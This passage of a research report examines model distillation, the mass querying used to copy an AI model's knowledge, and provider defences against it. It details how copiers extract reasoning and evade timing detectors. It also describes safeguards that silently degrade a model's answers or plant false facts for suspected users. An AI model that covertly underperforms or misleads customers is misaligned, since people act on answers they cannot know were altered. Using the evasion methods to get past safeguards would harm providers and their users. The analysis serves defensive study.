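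Khilar tested this method on traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models, by adding artificial campaigns to three hours of real requests. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the software ranked the rest among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For four common types of dispatcher, a campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen other account 94–100% of the time after 20 minutes.

A good ranking can still put innocent accounts near the top, because they far outnumber the campaign's accounts. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, the figure for a random dispatcher was 97%, but for a campaign of n accounts, only 72% of the top n belonged to it. For another common dispatcher, the two figures were 76% and 29%.

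Searching without any suspects worked less well. The software failed to find an artificial campaign with a fixed rotation in any of the three hours. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If those requests had been assigned at random, a typical account's total would have differed from the average by about 14, so such similar totals are strong evidence of a shared counter. A later search, which Khilar hadn't planned, found a similar group of 56 accounts. Nobody outside the service knows who runs these groups or whether they are doing anything wrong.

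A search like this also takes longer as the number of accounts grows. Khilar's formula for the time it needs is

T = κ²Nτ/θ²,

where N is the number of accounts, τ is how long an account's activity stays related to itself, θ is the strength of the pattern, and κ is a correction for the irregularity of real traffic. Khilar had to raise κ from 1.9 to 3.2 after seeing the Chutes data, which makes the search 2.8 times longer. With the higher value, the formula predicts that the group of 46 should become detectable among 3,014 accounts after 59 minutes, and the software found it at 60. Among 100,000 accounts, the same pattern would take about 33 hours. The cheese operator could be finished in minutes.

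Khilar names two arrangements, pinned keys and steady open loops, that produce the same timestamps as honest, unconnected customers, so no timing test can tell them apart from those customers. They barely slow the attacker when each account has a generous quota. When quotas were tight and the attacker could run only a few workers at once, the best evasion kept 55–61% of the normal speed. Even at that speed, the cheese map would take less than twenty minutes instead of ten.

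One independent researcher, Khilar, wrote both studies, and the second takes its figures for content monitoring from the first. Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published the ones that failed, 74 of 184 in the October paper and 16 of 68 in the November one. This makes the successes more believable, but every campaign with a known answer was artificial.

### Experiments by the provider

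A provider can also intervene and see how accounts react. In Khilar's timing study, the gateway in front of the model secretly picks half of the requests on average, at random, and delays the end of each of their answers by 150 milliseconds. If a worker waits for an answer before using another account, a delay in that answer also makes the other account's next request late. The software then randomly reassigns which requests are labeled as delayed, 1,999 times. If no reassignment produces an effect as large as the real one, unconnected accounts would give such a result at most 1 time in 2,000.

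The method worked on several live groups, but small random delays on the client's side (jitter) defeat it. The method also slows down every customer it covers, by an average of 76 milliseconds, so Khilar recommends it only for accounts already under suspicion.

The October study proposes a slower version, in which the provider reduces the speed of a suspected group at randomly chosen times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work. It also flagged harmless teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time, because a company's software may switch to a second account when the first slows down to keep its service running.

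### Classes, companies and other innocent groups

A company that spreads its work over ten keys, the credentials its programs use to send requests, looks exactly like a campaign in Khilar's timing tests. In one test, the software started from two of the company's keys and found the rest without error, a better result than it got for most of the campaigns. If all the keys are on one bill, the provider already knows they belong together and can ask the customer about them. The difficult cases are resellers, teams that share accounts, and services that compare models. One group in the Chutes data had 16 accounts that sent exactly 273 requests each, and each account used a different model. This was probably someone testing 16 models at once.

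Innocent coordinated groups can easily outnumber campaigns. If there are ten of them for each campaign and a search finds every coordinated group, only 1 in 11 of its alarms points to a campaign. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to find accounts linked to one already under suspicion, not to identify the first suspicious account. If that first account is innocent, the software will find the innocent accounts linked to it just as easily.

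Whether a school class resembles a group of accounts dividing up a domain map depends on the assignment. If 30 students get the same worksheet about cheese, they ask nearly the same questions before the same deadline. Their accounts share a topic and a time, but they repeat each other constantly, which accounts dividing up a map would not do. If the teacher instead gives each student a different cheese and asks the class to build a shared database with twenty facts about each, the students are dividing a small domain map among 30 accounts. Their 600 questions will follow the same template, complement each other and rarely overlap.

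The provider could recognise the class from school email addresses or by asking the teacher. Without that information, it could mistakenly suspend all 30 students at once, which would affect more people than a false alarm about one account. If the provider suspends a proxy network's accounts, many of the people affected may not know that they share those accounts with a copier.

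## Limiting access and making answers less useful to a copier

A provider can act against copying before someone gets access to the model, while they ask questions, through the answers it gives, or after the copy exists. Companies and researchers designed most of these defences to protect reasoning and coding skill. Facts are harder to protect because honest customers need the same answers the copier wants. A useful defence would have to stop the copier, slow them down or leave proof of the copying, and still let a cook find out whether Taleggio is made from raw milk.

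### Identity checks, quotas and prices

Identity checks and regional limits don't change the answers, so approved customers get the full service. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. This didn't prevent the campaigns reported in February, which Anthropic describes as violating its regional restrictions. Stricter checks would raise the cost of each false account, which matters to someone who needs 24,000 of them. Someone copying a model's knowledge of cheese under their real name, with a valid card and an address in a permitted country, would pass. The check would help only later, because the provider would know whom to ban or sue.

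Quotas do little against an operator with hundreds of accounts. A quota low enough to slow an operator with one account, such as 50 questions a day, would also slow a grocer who needs facts about 3,000 cheeses. The provider would have to lift the quota for customers with a good reason, after checking who they are and what they do.

Higher prices are even worse at separating copiers from ordinary users. The provider would have to charge a dollar per question to make the cheese map cost $10,000, while Claude Haiku 5.5 answers a question for less than a hundredth of a cent. A provider could instead raise the price as an account covers more of a domain, much as B4B adds more noise. The cook would not notice, but the grocer and the auditor would pay as much as the operator, and an operator who opened a second account would start again at the low price.

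### Why a provider can hide reasoning but not a fact

A model asked about Taleggio might produce 1,000 tokens of reasoning about Italian cheese rules and then a one-sentence answer for the customer. A copier who wants to teach a student model to reason would value the reasoning more, because the student can imitate its steps on other problems. The provider can hide the reasoning, or show only a summary, and still give the customer an answer. But it can't hide the answer without withdrawing the service, and the answer is all a copier needs to copy that piece of knowledge.

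Hiding the reasoning makes skills harder to copy. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the other scored 71.8%. OpenAI found that training on the exact reasoning gave a similar advantage in cybersecurity tests.

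Some operators therefore try to get models to reveal their hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company responded by restricting which models and accounts can reuse a record of earlier reasoning. It also added a two-stage classifier that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, bans and, since 24 September, charges for some of the blocked requests.

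Anthropic estimates that these measures cut "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate covers only reasoning tokens, not all the data harvested. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) says the company acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new protections, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

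The figure doesn't apply to factual answers. An operator could fill in the cheese map without extracting any reasoning tokens, so Anthropic's measure would register nothing. The classifier's false positive rate, which Anthropic puts below 0.1%, doesn't apply either, because a classifier can recognise a request for hidden reasoning, but a question about Taleggio looks the same whoever asks it. Anthropic often closed accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, but the cheese operator could finish in ten minutes.

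Limiting access also burdens honest developers. Some had to rewrite software that used the features Anthropic restricted. Others will be charged for legitimate requests that are blocked. A provider that wrongly blocked 0.1% of 100 million legitimate requests would block 100,000. Anthropic also gave up substantial revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic totaled trillions of tokens.

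OpenAI reports similar progress in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong. This is a good objection for agents that can delete files or spend money, but for a question about cheese, the reasoning matters much less to both the customer and the copier.

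### DistillGuard: altering every answer

A provider can also change the answers. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of this idea, in three classes:

- Perturbation: a second model paraphrases each answer lightly, moderately or heavily.
- Poisoning: the target writes a plausible but wrong answer to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts.
- Throttling: software strips out the working and leaves the final answer, or cuts the response off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

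The target, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths prompts, 3,000 programming prompts and 4,000 open-ended ones. Jiang then trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on each altered set of answers and on the unaltered set. The three benchmarks were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval+ (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that another model marks out of 10).

Jiang measures the cost to users by giving the target itself the same tests with the defence switched on:

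cost = 1 − (target's score with the defence / target's score without it).

The last column of the table averages this cost over the three tests.

| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, code (%) | Student, conversation | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
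| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only one of the 27 student scores fell by more than 7%. Some defences did more harm to the customer than to the copier. With 30% wrong answers, the target's maths score for paying customers dropped from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student trained on those answers scored 66.6%.

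Removing the working appears to be the exception, since it halved the student's maths score. It also cut the target's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd, because Jiang describes the software as deleting the working only after the target has finished the problem. The final answer should therefore be as accurate as before. Perhaps the software often deleted the answer too, or the marking program couldn't parse what was left. Either fault could also have spoiled the student's training data, so this defence may be weaker than the student's score suggests.

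The other results could make the defences look weaker than they are. None of the ten experiments tests the student without training. If the student learned little from the unaltered answers, altering them couldn't reduce its learning by much. Jiang also notes that the student and target come from the same family of models, which may make copying easier. On the other hand, the simulated copier trained on every answer without checking any, so a more careful one would probably do better.

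These benchmarks mostly test skill, so they don't measure how much of a cheese map the operator could still collect. Even without an experiment, it's fairly clear that most of the defences would leave the facts intact. A paraphrase of "Brie is made from cow's milk" still contains the fact, a 100-token answer is too short to be affected by a 512-token limit, and removing the working still leaves the answer, which is the part the operator wants.

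Poisoning may damage a store of facts more than it damaged the student. A student can learn algebra from 7,000 good solutions despite 3,000 bad ones, but a store usually has only one answer for each slot. Poisoning 30% of the answers would turn about 2,400 of the 8,000 correct ones into errors. The cook would get wrong answers just as often and would be less likely to notice. An operator can compare answers or look for outside confirmation, while a cook with a pregnant guest may ask once whether a cheese is made from raw milk and then serve it.

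Newer methods try to change the text without making it wrong. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of answers, drawing on evidence that much of a student's improvement in reasoning comes from imitating the teacher's style. Changing the style doesn't hide facts, such as which milk goes into Brie. Even for reasoning, claims of success need care. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that whether one well-known defence is judged to work depends on assumptions about the attacker's query budget, other data and way of using the interface. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same defence can look effective until the student gets further training by trial and error.

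A provider could limit the damage by altering answers only for suspected copiers, as the US agencies' advisory recommends. With a million accounts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 innocent customers would get worse answers. If the provider blocked them instead, they would at least know something had happened and could appeal.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement that some safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would make the model less effective without notifying the user. These safeguards target people developing competing models, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said that users can see its measures against distillation attempts, unlike these safeguards. Visible measures seem better for factual questions, because a customer who doesn't know that an answer has been altered may act on it.

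### Honeypots and pooled answers

*Let Them Steal* describes a honeypot, a decoy that wastes an attacker's time, made of facts that are true but nearly useless for the student's intended task. For medicine, a model proposed obsolete theories such as humoral pathology, along with obscure classifications and procedures. Software kept only those that barely changed a test model's exam score and linked 1,500 of them so that each answer leads to three more decoys.

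The defence scores each question in a session. With the published settings, the score is

0.20 + 0.15 (if the question has at least 8 tokens) + 0.15 (if it contains words such as "explain" or "which") + min(0.35, 0.7n/B),

where n is the number of questions so far and B is the attacker's expected budget. When the score passes 0.6, the software adds a sentence to the normal answer that mentions a decoy. With B = 500, a run of long questions with the right keywords passes the threshold at the 72nd. A medical student revising for an exam could do the same. The student would get some irrelevant remarks about old medicine, but the answers would still be correct, which makes this defence much gentler than poisoning.

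Across medicine, finance and law, the honeypot reduced the student's agreement with the target by an average of 6.2%. It exploits attacks that base each question on the previous answer. The cheese operator has a fixed list of questions, so it would ignore the hints. A crawl would follow them, but the decoys are true, so they would add 1,500 entries to the store. At the prices of the cheese map, 1,500 questions cost between 8 cents and about $7. *Let Them Steal* treats the number of questions as the attacker's main constraint, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that cost $1.31 for 500 questions.

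*Let Them Steal* acknowledges that splitting the questions among accounts weakens the honeypot further. An account that asks only 20 questions never scores above 0.53 with these settings.

*HoneypotNet* (2025) uses a different kind of decoy to protect classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The protected classifier returns a mixture of correct and poisoned probabilities, so that a copy works badly and carries a mark of its origin. This method requires an interface that returns probabilities rather than only text.

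*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a defense against copiers who use many accounts. Models choose their words partly at random, and normally the random choices for different accounts are independent. This method links them, so that each account gets answers of the usual quality and variety, but the pooled answers are less varied than independent ones would be. Similarly, if two people each roll a die and a hidden mechanism makes both dice land on the same number, each person sees a fair die, but pooling their results gives only half as much information as independent rolls would. In tests that included image requests spread over 50 accounts, student models trained on the pooled output did worse.

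This method does not harm honest customers, but it works by reducing variety, and correct answers to a factual question already vary little. Each of the 500 cheese accounts is used to ask about a different cheese, and the copier needs only one answer per slot. The method might do more to hinder the search for names, because 50 accounts used to request a list of cheeses could get similar lists. It could also make an operator overconfident, because the same wrong answer from two accounts would look like independent confirmation.

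### Watermarks and marker facts

Other defences help a provider prove copying after it has happened. A text watermark slightly changes how often a model uses certain words, in a pattern that the provider can later test for. A student model trained on watermarked text can inherit the pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *Can LLM Watermarking Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* examines whether rewording the training data, or treating the student after training, can remove the pattern. Storing the answers as facts removes it even if the copier doesn't intend to, because a triple such as (Brie, made from, cow's milk) keeps none of the original wording.

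A marker has to be part of the fact itself to survive this. Mapmakers have long used invented places as markers. In the 1930s, General Drafting put a non-existent hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. Someone later opened an Agloe General Store at the spot, apparently taking the name from General Drafting's map. By the time Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, which looked like proof of copying, the store was already there.

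A provider could plant false cheese facts in the same way. Suppose it gives each of 20 obscure cheeses an invented ageing time, chosen from 50 plausible values. A model that had never seen the target's answers would have a 2% chance of matching any one of these times, and about a 1 in 26,000 chance of matching at least 5 of the 20. Finding even 5 of them in a student's answers would therefore be strong evidence of copying.

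The calculation assumes that the target is the only source of the false facts. If customers repeat them on websites, other developers may collect them there without copying the target. A copier can also remove markers by checking the facts it collects. The automatic judge in *Beyond Questions* accepted only 2.2% of false facts, so at that rate fewer than one of the 20 markers would survive on average. The provider can look for markers only in a copy it can question or read, so it can't find them in a store that a company keeps for its own staff.

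The provider has to weigh this uncertain benefit against the harm of knowingly telling customers something false. An invented ageing time is a nuisance to a cheesemaker, but an invented drug dose could kill someone, and the provider wouldn't control who read it. Markers about invented cheeses would mislead fewer people, since customers rarely ask about a cheese they have never heard of, but the names would still appear when someone asked for a list.

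For facts, using the target's ordinary mistakes as markers seems clearly better than planting new ones, because it adds no falsehoods. If 2,000 of the cheese answers are wrong, the provider already has plenty of markers. It could pick out errors that no other model makes, record them with a date, and then correct them in its own service. If another model later repeated the old errors, that would suggest it was copied from the target, though the provider would still need to rule out a shared web page as the origin.

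### Contracts, courts and shared intelligence

Proof of copying is useful only if the provider can act on it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone directory's publisher had included fictitious listings, and four of them appeared in a rival's directory. The publisher still lost in the US Supreme Court, because US copyright doesn't protect facts.

Trade secret law may not help much either. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks a trade secret claim over distillation attacks, as the AI companies describe them, is "very unlikely" to succeed. It also warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. It thinks providers could have stronger claims under US computer fraud law if someone used a false identity or got round access limits. Those claims would help against a coordinated actor with thousands of false accounts. A provider would mostly have to rely on its contract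 against a single operator using their own name, and the contract doesn't bind anyone who later receives the store.

Sharing intelligence also works best against coordinated actors, because they reuse payment details, software and proxy networks. OpenAI now bans whole networks, closing thousands or tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, since copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Copiers seeking common facts can still use an open-weight model that no provider monitors. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a researcher whom one company wrongly lists as a copier could lose access to several models at once.

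### What honest users give up

Identity checks increase the privacy risk of reviewing accounts, because they can connect a named person to their questions about an illness. Sharing the records with other companies increases the risk further. A provider could reduce it by comparing payment details and question templates before anyone reads the conversations, and by sharing evidence about infrastructure instead of the text of those conversations.

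These defenses are especially likely to hinder independent research, because an audit can look just like an attack. Altered answers would make an audit meaningless, since the researchers couldn't tell the model's own errors from those the provider added. A research exemption would help, provided that someone other than the provider decides who gets it, because a provider could exclude the auditors most likely to embarrass it.

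A single operator is most vulnerable to quotas, limits on domain coverage and account reviews, which all depend on the questions coming from one account. Identity checks, account linking and shared intelligence do more against a coordinated actor, who has to keep hundreds of accounts active. Paraphrasing answers, hiding reasoning and adding watermarks do little against either if the goal is only to collect correct facts.

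When only a small part of the provider's knowledge is exclusive, a better option is to leave Brie open to everyone and put that part behind a separate service with verified customers, individual contracts and low quotas. This would work against both kinds of operator, because each new account would need its own approval. But if the exclusive part covers rare tropical diseases, a clinic without the right paperwork would also lose access to it.
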